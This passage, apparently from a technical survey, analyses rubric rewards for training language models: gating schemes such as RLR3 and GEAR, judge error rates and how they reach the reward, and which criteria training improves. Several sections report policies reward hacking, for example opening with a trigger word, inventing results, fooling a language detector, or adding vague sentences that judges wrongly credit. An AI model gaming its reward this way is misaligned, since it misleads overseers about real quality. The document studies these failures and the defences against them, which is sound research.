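Gates can also punish behavior discovered during training. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) have a judge compare the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the policy has found a loophole, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds one that forbids the trick. Breaking a criterion that forbids a trick sets the entire reward to zero, so meeting other criteria can't make up for it. If all responses in a group use the same trick, though, they all get 0 and the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

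A softer design keeps failures below successes without discarding the rubric score. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) scores generated applications in stages: valid format, valid source code, apparent ability to run, and finally the rubric. An application that passes the first three stages gets

$$r = 0.2 + 0.8\,(1 - P)$$

where $P$ is the sum of penalties for rubric faults, capped just below 1. An application with many faults still earns more than 0.2 and outranks one that failed an earlier stage. When every application in a group passes those stages, this rescaling does not change the advantages.

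### RLR3: remapped scores and a mask

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate for questions about images. Its method, RLR3, labels each criterion as essential or additional. Where possible, a language model only extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the correct value. For other criteria, a judge scores the response 0, 0.5 or 1. RLR3 then computes the reward in three steps.

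1. For each criterion, the method stretches the scores within the response group, so that small differences count for more.
2. A weighted sum combines the stretched scores.
3. A mask sets the sum to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1.

The first step replaces the score $s_i$ of response $i$ with

$$\tilde s_i = \ell + (u - \ell)\,\frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

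Here $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the group's lowest and highest scores. The lower end $\ell$ is 0 if the lowest score is below a threshold and 0.5 otherwise. The upper end $u$ is 1 if the highest score is above the threshold and 0.5 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, four transcriptions of a text that score 0.90, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98 become 0.5, 0.63, 0.81 and 1. If all four scored below 0.5, the results would lie between 0 and 0.5, so none of them could get full credit. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 stay as they are.

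Because the mask uses the stretched scores, it can also give good responses zero reward. Suppose two essential criteria both have the four scores above, and one response gets 0.95 on each. Both scores become 0.81, so the mask counts two partial successes and sets the reward to 0. The mask allows one partial success but not two, however small the raw errors are. How often this happens depends on how many essential criteria use finely graded scores.

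The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three public datasets and compared RLR3 with a plain answer check. The untrained policy averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks. Training with the answer check raised this average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for the three datasets, and training with RLR3 raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. For each run, they reported the checkpoint with the best average on those same benchmarks. RLR3 differs from the answer check in its criteria, scoring method and aggregation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect.

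They also kept only prompts on which at least one of eight trial responses got no credit on an essential criterion. This left out prompts on which the gate would rarely take effect.

### GEAR: credit that depends on a prerequisite

A gate affects the whole reward, but some conditions concern only one or two criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen et al., 2026) describes a response that misinterprets a patient's evidence but still earns points for using evidence. The paper calls this false credit propagation, which occurs when a criterion adds a reward or penalty even though the condition that makes it relevant is absent. The verdict on each criterion may be correct, but the error arises when the sum ignores how the criteria relate.

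Their method, GEAR, first builds a graph of these relations from the prompt and the rubric. A parent criterion can be a weak prerequisite for a child criterion, a strong prerequisite, or an activation condition that determines whether the child applies. In one medical example, explaining that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal is a strong prerequisite for concluding that low potassium is an unlikely cause. Suggesting a muscle strain is only a weak prerequisite for recommending warm compresses.

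Each relation has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of the child's score that remains when the parent fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation condition. The judge gives every criterion a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1. GEAR then works through the graph from parents to children and computes an adjusted score:

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

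$\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of parents of criterion $i$. If the judge gives the potassium conclusion 0.9 but its prerequisite only 0.1, the conclusion's adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. If the prerequisite scores 0.95 instead, the adjusted score is 0.86. The reward is a normalized weighted sum of the adjusted scores. In the four-response example, making criterion 1 a strong prerequisite for the other three would lower B's reward from 0.4 to 0.08, close to the effect of a gate.

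Lv and colleagues trained policies with GRPO on medical, writing and legal prompts. Qwen3-8B judged responses during training, and Qwen3-32B scored the results. In the "hard gates" condition, a failed parent criterion removes its child's score completely. The table shows averages over three benchmarks, with three runs per cell for the first two policies and one for the last.

| Policy | Weighted sum | Hard gates | GEAR |
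|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.1 | 66.7 | 75.8 |

GEAR outscored the sum by at least 5.5 points on every benchmark for every policy. In blind comparisons of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred GEAR's in 73% of the pairs that were not ties. The gain depended on which criteria were linked. On HealthBench, with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the sum scored 56.7 and a graph with randomly rearranged links scored 55.8. Using one retention factor for all links gave 60.4, and the full method gave 62.9. Writing the conditions into the text of each criterion and keeping the plain sum gave about half of the gain, averaged over two policies and all three benchmarks.

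Hard gates did worse than ignoring the relations, probably because one wrong verdict on a parent, or one wrong link, erases credit that a response deserved. RLR3 improved on its baseline with a hard mask, but its setting was more forgiving. Programs checked 61% of the criteria in its judge's training data, and the trained judge was right on 95% of criteria. GEAR's graphs for HealthBench had about as many links as criteria, so an error could remove credit in many places.

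The measurements of false credit are less convincing. Lv and colleagues report that GEAR reduced unsupported credit and penalties by 96.5%. However, a single failed prerequisite leaves the child at least 60% of its score if the prerequisite is weak and at least 20% if it is strong. A reduction that large is possible only if most of the broken links were activation conditions or the children had several failed parents. On 300 human-labeled cases, the reduction was 88%, from 0.082 to 0.010.

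Activation conditions can also remove a penalty that should apply. The instructions for building the graph include a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, with "Mentions the patient is pregnant" as its activation condition. With a retention factor of 0, a response that recommends the drug without mentioning the pregnancy receives no penalty. The condition should depend on whether the patient in the prompt is pregnant, not on whether the response mentions it.

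### What each rule needs in advance

In these experiments, language models wrote nearly all of the added structure. The amount differs between the methods.

| Rule | Added to each rubric | Chosen once for all rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | Nothing | Rating scale |
| Gate | A mark on each essential criterion | What counts as failing |
| ProRubric | Two to five dimensions, each with a description and a failure clause | Range for the number of dimensions |
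| RLR3 | Essential or additional labels, reference values, choice of checking program | Threshold and mask rules |
| GEAR | A role for each criterion and a relation for each plausible pair | Three retention factors |

On HealthBench, GEAR has an average of 21 candidate pairs per rubric, or about 107,000 across all 5,000 conversations. Marking which criteria are essential would take about 57,000 yes-or-no decisions. Qwen3-8B labeled the pairs. Two people checked 180 of the resulting links and found 92% valid, but this check doesn't measure how many links the model missed.

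ProRubric automatically checks that every criterion belongs to exactly one dimension, but not that the new descriptions are medically correct. RLR3 has a more useful test for prompts with a trustworthy answer. It instructs the model that writes the rubric to confirm that this answer satisfies every essential criterion. A developer who marks gates by hand could run the same test with one good answer per prompt, which would catch a wrongly marked gate before it sets the reward of correct responses to zero.

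## How judge errors on single criteria reach the reward

Marking the right gates does not help if the judge misreads the responses. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. They report that a weak rubric judge, measured against a panel of frontier models, had 10.3% false passes (crediting a criterion the response misses) and 6.8% false fails (denying credit for one it meets) on medical criteria. On science criteria, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%.

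The harm depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number. Random errors are equally likely for all responses that meet a criterion, and equally likely for all that miss it. A shared error affects several verdicts at once, as when a confident tone leads the judge to pass a response on every criterion. A one-sided error always goes the same way for responses with a certain feature, such as when the judge passes any answer that names the right topic. Averaging over criteria reduces the effect of random errors, helps less with shared ones, and doesn't reduce a one-sided error that recurs on every criterion.

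### Random errors in a weighted sum

Let $\rho^+$ be the false-pass rate on a criterion and $\rho^-$ the false-fail rate. If $v$ is the correct verdict and $\tilde v$ the judge's, the expected verdict is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde v \mid v] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,v$$

The first term is the same for every response in a group, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. The factor $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$ shrinks the average reward gap between a response that meets the criterion and one that misses it. With both error rates at 10%, the gap for a criterion worth 0.4 of the reward is 0.32. $J$ equals the reward gain for pass/fail verdicts, which averaged 0.71 in the measurements of Fan and colleagues. At $J = 0$ the verdict carries no information about whether the response meets the criterion, and below 0 training favors responses that miss it.

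Random errors also scatter the reward around its expected value. A verdict that is wrong 10% of the time has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.3. Multiplying a verdict by its share of the total weight, $w_j/\sum_k w_k$, multiplies its variance by the square of that share. The variances of independent errors add up, so the noise in the reward has the variance

$$\tau^2\,\frac{\sum_j w_j^2}{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2} = \frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}$$

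Bhattarai and colleagues use the effective number of criteria in their case for partial credit. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For four criteria with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, it is 100/30 = 3.3 rather than 4, because the heaviest criterion contributes more than its share of the noise. It is also 3.3 for a rubric with one criterion of weight 10 and nine of weight 1.

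In the four-response example, a 10% error rate therefore adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.16 to each reward and about 0.23 to the difference between two rewards. Errors will often reverse response D's lead of 0.1 over A, but rarely C's lead of 0.5 over A.

### Errors that several criteria share

Now suppose that the errors on any two criteria have a correlation $r$. The variance of the noise becomes

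$$\tau^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

Adding criteria shrinks the second term, but the first stays at $r\tau^2$. With $\tau = 0.3$ and ten equally weighted criteria, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.095 if the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.159 with ten criteria and 0.137 with a hundred, and it stays above 0.134 however many are added. Shen and colleagues' bound for overlapping criteria has the same structure.

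One likely source of correlation is the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality affects the ratings of others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay scoring and found a mean residual correlation of 0.264 between a judge's ratings, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. Human raters were in the same range, and on two essay sets no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone of the two humans. If errors on rubric criteria had the same correlation, averaging any number of criteria would reduce noise no more than averaging 3.8 independent ones. The method of Yazdani and colleagues, which discounts criteria that disagree with the rest, would not help much, because criteria that share an error agree with each other.

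A panel of judges has the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had a mean correlation of 0.39. Putting that number and nine equal votes into the formula gives 0.458, so the panel was equivalent to 1/0.458 = 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether a different kind of model makes different mistakes. It compares language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities over the permitted answers and writes no text, on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of a response and a criterion. When Jev was confidently wrong, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. This weakens a common safeguard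 in the training studies, which is to score the trained policy with a second judge. The second judge can catch errors that only the training judge makes, but it will miss many that both make.

Errors shared by the responses in a group do less harm because they cancel out of the advantage. If the errors on a criterion have correlation $c$ across the group, only a fraction $1-c$ of their variance remains in the advantage. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 across eight responses for rule-based answer checks, though some of that correlation may reflect the difficulty of the prompt.

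### What thresholds do to errors

Under an all-or-nothing reward, a single wrongly failed criterion removes the whole reward, so judge errors don't average out. If the judge independently fails each criterion that a response meets 5% of the time, a perfect response gets the full reward on a ten-criterion rubric with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. With 20 criteria, the probability is about 36%.

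The threshold is not worse in every respect, though. The table shows how often each reward rule ranks a perfect response above one that misses a single criterion when the judge's false-pass and false-fail rates are both 5% and its errors are independent.

| Outcome | Equal-weight sum | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect response scores higher | 70% | 58% |
| Tie | 23% | 41% |
| Incomplete response scores higher | 7% | 1% |

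The threshold turns most errors into ties and rarely ranks the incomplete response higher, because that requires a false pass on the one criterion the response misses. A sum keeps more of the signal but gives the incomplete response a clear advantage more often. If all the false fails fell on the same few responses, a perfect response would get the full reward from the threshold 95% of the time instead of 60%. Correlated errors, which set a minimum on the noise in a sum, therefore make a threshold more reliable.

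Some evaluations have the same weakness as strict rewards. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, passes a submission only if every relevant rubric item passes, so the result can change if the judge rates a single item differently on a second run. The paper therefore measures judge consistency by having two judges each grade the same 52 submissions four times.

In the four-response example, individual errors have very different effects. The table gives the advantages with correct verdicts and with one wrong pass.

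| Response | Sum, correct verdicts | Sum, B wrongly passes criterion 1 | Sum, C wrongly passes criterion 4 | All-or-nothing, C wrongly passes criterion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.73 | −1.21 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| B | −0.73 | +0.73 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| C | +1.70 | +1.21 | +1.71 | +1.73 |
| D | −0.24 | −0.73 | −0.30 | −0.58 |

The wrong pass on criterion 1 raises B's reward from 0.4 to 0.8, so the update makes B more likely even though B misses the most important criterion. It also discourages D three times as strongly as it would with correct verdicts, although the judge made no mistake about D. The wrong pass on criterion 4 hardly matters under the sum. Under an all-or-nothing reward, it makes C the only rewarded response and creates the entire update, because correct verdicts would give this group no signal. C happens to be the best of the four, but the update also reinforces leaving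 out criterion 4.

### Judges that repeat their own mistakes

Running the judge repeatedly on the same response reveals only the random part of its errors, which can be very small on separate pass/fail criteria. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 judged 30 responses five times each and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria.

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that their training judge, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with itself 98.3% of the time over ten repeated gradings of ten solutions to math problems. On 664 criteria from 100 solutions, it agreed with human annotators only 89.3% of the time. Some of the disagreement with humans must come from the annotators' own errors, but repeating the grading would not remove the rest. Replacing GPT-OSS-20B with a four-billion-parameter judge lowered the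 policy's average over six math benchmarks by 1.53 points. In that experiment an ordinary answer check supplied the main part of the advantage, which limits the damage a poor rubric judge can do.

Broad ratings are much less repeatable than separate verdicts on single criteria. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had two models each rate answers from the conversation benchmark MT-Bench three times. Agreement between the repeated ratings, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1, where 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement. Separate verdicts avoid most of this noise, as well as the drifting weights that Zheng and colleagues found in overall scores, but they don't remove the systematic errors.

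### Small judges

A judge's size is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. Xie and colleagues read verdicts from the same Qwen3 models in several ways and compared them with GPT-4o's verdicts on science criteria. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal importance to met and unmet criteria and is 1 for perfect agreement. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts scored 0.443, while a small classifier trained on the same model's internal state scored 0.835. The internal state evidently contained much of the information needed to judge a criterion, but the written verdicts did not reliably reflect it.

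They then used each classifier as the judge in GRPO training of a four-billion-parameter policy.

| Size of the judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed responses | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

Agreement rises with judge size, but the policy's score peaks with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The researchers suggest that the larger judges gave the policy's responses probabilities close to the maximum, which left GRPO with smaller differences within each group. Each judge was used in only one training run, so part of the pattern may be chance. GPT-4o also labeled the classifiers' training data and scored the final policies, so errors the judges learned from its labels would not lower the scores. In a blind comparison, human reviewers still preferred the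 trained policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions.

The classifiers work best when their training labels come from the domain they are used in. One trained on science criteria reached 0.718 on medical criteria, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medical labels.

### Credit for vague statements

*MetaRubric* studies vacuous credit, a one-sided error in which a judge passes a criterion although the response lacks the required information or action. In its example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still passes the criterion.

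To find out how common this is, the researchers took 1,000 responses that the judge had credited during training. GPT-5.5 wrote two edited versions of each: one with only the content that satisfied the criterion removed, and one with only the generic statements removed.

| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
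| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A judge that checked for the required content would have withdrawn nearly all the credit in the first column. GPT-4o-mini withdrew 18%, only 11 points more than when the edit left that content intact. The newer judge did better but still passed more than two thirds of the responses whose required content had been removed. Some edits may have left traces of that content, which would make both judges look worse than they are.

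When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with either judge, the training reward rose while the score from three stronger judges fell. That score counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed, but this strictness alone would not make it fall during training.

In their remedy, the judge gives three scores per criterion: whether the response fulfills the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the available evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. An answer that states the wrong sample size contains the requested item but does not fulfill the requirement, so it scores low. Removing both these checks and a cap on responses that make unsupported claims elsewhere lowered the score by 1.22 points on a hard subset of HealthBench and by 2.59 on a dental imaging benchmark. Each figure comes from a single training run.

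### How good a judge has to be

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt et al., 2026) reports the broadest test of judge quality in rubric training. The researchers screened 52 models as judges on HealthBench and selected 12, from strong commercial models to weak open ones. Each judged the training responses of Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical tasks from HealthBench. For the largest policy, they also judged responses to legal and financial tasks from PRBench. Training used GRPO with eight responses per prompt, and the reward was a weighted sum of the judge's pass/fail verdicts. The frontier models Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then scored the trained policies and served as the reference for the judges' accuracy.

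The table shows some of the results on hard HealthBench tasks. $J$ is an estimate from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Training judge | Accuracy | $J$ | 8-billion policy | 1.7-billion policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.81 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.79 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.32 | no completed run |
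| Qwen3-8B | 0.77 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.52 | below 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | | | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Judges with accuracies from 0.65 to 0.85 mostly produced similar policies. Averaged over all three subjects, the largest policy scored within 0.010 of the best judge's result in each comparison when trained with Gemma 4 26B, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Grading 1,000 tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. An even cheaper rule for choosing a judge scored 0.027 below the best judge on average and achieved 82% of the available improvement, but only 46% on the full HealthBench mix.

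Grok 4.20's results fit the averaging argument. It repeated its verdicts only 66.7% of the time, yet the policy trained with it had the highest score on the full HealthBench mix, 0.46. Qwen3-8B had about the same $J$ as Grok 4.20 on fixed responses, but the policy trained with it ended well below its starting point. Its errors must have been of a different kind, though the researchers could not determine the cause. LFM2 24B passed criteria almost regardless of whether the response met them, and answers from the smallest policy trained with it shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

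Unlike most earlier work on noisy rewards, the study covers rubric rewards. It does not cover thresholds, since all rewards were sums over rubrics averaging 11 to 18 criteria, which dilutes single errors. Its evidence on systematic errors is indirect. The judges were real models with their own biases, but Plesner and colleagues did not test whether the policies exploited those biases, and the reference models may share some of them. The three reference models were unanimous on only 81.5% of 454 criteria. Answers on the legal and financial tasks grew from around 2,000 tokens to the 5,000-token limit with every judge, which could mean fuller answers or padding that all the judges rewarded. The researchers never trained a policy with one of the reference models. They also did not repeat runs under controlled conditions, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little, and they chose Gemma 4 26B after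 seeing the training results.

### Why training finds false passes

Training tolerates random errors surprisingly well. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a seven-billion-parameter policy reached 72.0% on a math benchmark with the rewards for 40% of the questions inverted, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Another model of similar size, however, collapsed at 30%. In a separate set of coding experiments, inverting the rewards of whole groups at rates up to 15% lowered scores by less than two points, while inverting 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. Dividing by the group's standard deviation probably explains part of this difference. If all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, inverting all their rewards leaves the group uniform and produces no update, but inverting one gives that wrong response an advantage of +2.65.

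A random error does not depend on what the policy writes, so the policy cannot learn to get more of them. A consistent false pass is triggered by some feature of the response, and responses with that feature score above their group's average. The update makes these responses more likely, so the judge makes the mistake more often and later updates reinforce the feature further. A consistent false fail becomes less frequent during training because the policy learns to avoid whatever triggers it.

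*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested the effect of judge errors by adding errors to a perfect answer check while training two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on decimal arithmetic. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting every correct answer written in English also mostly delayed learning, even though this meant almost all correct answers were rejected at the start. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to fool the language detector.

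False passes did lasting damage. When the check accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and its true success rate stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the trigger word was "python", the policy wrote code-like text and made up the result, and its success rate fell to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the untrained policy produces the trigger and whether responses that contain it tend to be better or worse than average. A frequent trigger causes collapse if it tends to appear in bad answers and a plateau if it tends to appear in good ones, because in the second case the reward soon stops distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

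The error rate at the start did not predict the outcome. A check that accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one led to a plateau. A check that accepted only the half of that range on one side of the correct answer gave fewer false passes at first but produced a worse policy, because it pushed the policy steadily in one direction. Using a correct check on every tenth step largely fixed the plateaus, but preventing collapse required a correct check on every second step.

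These experiments used a single right-or-wrong reward, and Egashira and colleagues leave rubrics to future work. The closest evidence for judges comes from a study in Gupta and Joshi's survey that planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger judge reduces this kind of exploitation but cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

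A false pass on one criterion adds only that criterion's weight to the reward, but it can still remove the incentive to meet the criterion. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, one of which requires a warning about overcorrection. The policy gives the warning in 20% of its responses. The judge also passes any response that says to "monitor the patient closely", which 10% of them do, independently of the warning. Adding the vague sentence raises the expected reward by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and adding the real warning raises it by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. But the vague sentence fits any answer and takes no medical knowledge, so it becomes more common during training. Once 90% of responses contain it, adding the sentence to a response that lacks it still raises the expected reward by 0.08, while adding the warning raises it by only 0.01.

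If the judge instead passed a random 10% of the responses that lack the warning, including the warning would still add 0.09 on average, and no other sentence would raise the reward in its place. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a response that meets the other nine criteria can earn the entire reward by including the vague sentence.

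## Which criteria training improves and which it neglects

Even with a judge that never errs, training does not improve all criteria equally. A criterion is out of reach if no response in a group meets it and saturated if every response does. Either way it is inactive, because every response gets the same verdict and the criterion cancels out of the advantage, whatever its weight.

Both labels describe a group of responses, not the policy. If the policy meets a criterion in 10% of its responses, 43% of groups of eight will contain no response that meets it.

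### How much of the rubric is inactive

*RuACT* counted inactive criteria while training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions, using groups of eight responses. Of 122,768 prompt-criterion pairs, 25.19% were out of reach and 35.69% were saturated, so only about 39% could provide a training signal. Tyagi and colleagues had found similar shares for untrained policies. The total inactive share barely changed over the 200 training steps, and three quarters of the groups contained both out-of-reach and saturated criteria.

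In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write video scripts and recorded when each original criterion first became saturated, meaning that all eight scripts received full credit on it. The cumulative share of criteria that had reached this point rose throughout training, and more steeply toward the end. Because a cumulative share can't fall, it doesn't show whether the criteria stayed saturated.

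### Cheap criteria improve first

A weighted sum gives the same reward for meeting an easy criterion as for meeting a hard one of equal weight, and the policy usually starts closer to meeting the easy one. A criterion's update includes the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. This factor is 0.21 for a criterion that 30% of responses meet and 0.02 for one that 2% meet, so at equal weights the easier criterion gets an update more than ten times as large. If the harder criterion stays at 2%, the easier one keeps getting the larger update until 98% of responses meet it.

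Mahmoud and colleagues measured which kinds of criteria improved. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked responses before and after training. Another model sorted the 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts by what each criterion requires.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training | Change in points |
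|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 |
| Style and clear communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |
| Avoidance of something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |

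The trained policy improved most on disclaimers, which hold 8.4% of the weight but account for more than a fifth of the rise in the total score. A disclaimer such as advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer, while a specific statement requires the right fact for one question. Specific statements hold half the weight, and the trained policy still missed two thirds of them.

The criteria in the first five rows reward a response for containing something, and they hold 90.2% of the weight. The last two rows are absence criteria, which reward a response for not containing something, and their pass rate as a group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Saturation does not obviously explain the drop, because their average pass rates were in the range where a criterion has the most influence. However, the averages could hide prompts on which every response passed or every response failed.

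A more likely explanation is that absence criteria carry little weight and become harder to satisfy as responses get longer. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and each added sentence could violate one of these criteria. When responses to the same prompt were compared at different points in training, longer responses tended to meet more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length had no relation to meeting absence criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational.

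### Gains that a stronger panel rejected

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the training with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and also ran both versions on science prompts. Before training, they compared candidate judges with the panel's majority vote on responses from the untrained policy. Gupta and Joshi cite GPT-4o-mini's error rates. Each figure is a share of all verdicts.

| Judge | False passes, medicine | False passes, science |
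|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% |

These rates understate what happens during training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three panel judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share also rose by about 25 points in medicine with GPT-4o-mini.

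Part of that rise may come from slower learning, because a random false pass counts as new each time it recurs, and such errors make up more of the new credit once real improvements become rare. But random errors would not explain why the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing while the panel's score leveled off.

HealthBench scores, assigned by a separate judge, GPT-4.1, show the same split. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450.

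Since the training reward does not reveal such a decline, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write the same responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In all four runs the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at around the time the panel's score peaked.

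### Why judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model

The stronger judge reduced false credit, but the policy trained with it still lost to the untrained policy when the panel compared whole responses. The panel preferred the trained medical policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it did not. The panel also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

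| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, the quality that presence criteria reward most directly. As the policy met more of those criteria, its responses contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. The proportion of claims that were false did not change. A rubric that lists facts to include gives credit for those facts but rarely deducts points for false claims.

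Some of the gap comes from the judges' instructions, which included conciseness among the rated qualities and required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, fully accurate response. Judges without those instructions might have penalized length less. However, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found a loss of quality under a weighted sum, using physician-written criteria.

On HealthBench conversations, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24. The rubrics there give absence criteria 22.5% of the weight, and rankings with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5% of the clear cases, compared with 27.8%. This fits the explanation that the original rubrics require too much content and forbid too little. The responses also grew less on these prompts, so the rubrics may not be the only reason for the smaller drop.

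### Teaching what is out of reach and splitting what is saturated

Reweighting can't activate an inactive criterion, so *RuACT* supplies new information. The researchers first tested the untrained Qwen3-4B on 100 out-of-reach criteria. It met them in 1.13% of ordinary responses and in 91.25% of responses when the prompt stated the criterion. A generic instruction raised the rate only to 3.38%. Drawing 64 ordinary responses instead of eight produced a success on only 21% of the out-of-reach criteria.

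The policy could therefore do most of what these criteria ask but rarely did so unprompted. The 91.25% may be somewhat inflated, because a judge can pass a response that merely repeats the criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar effect with a stricter count, giving credit only when all three panel judges agreed. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B earned 75% of the reward with the medical rubric in its prompt and 25% without it. No training checkpoint reached 75% without the rubric in the prompt.

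For out-of-reach criteria, *RuACT* uses a frozen copy of the policy as a teacher:

1. The method adds up to three of these criteria, those with the largest weights, to the prompt, and the copy writes one guided response.
2. If this response earns a higher total reward than all eight ordinary ones, the method continues. Otherwise it skips the prompt.
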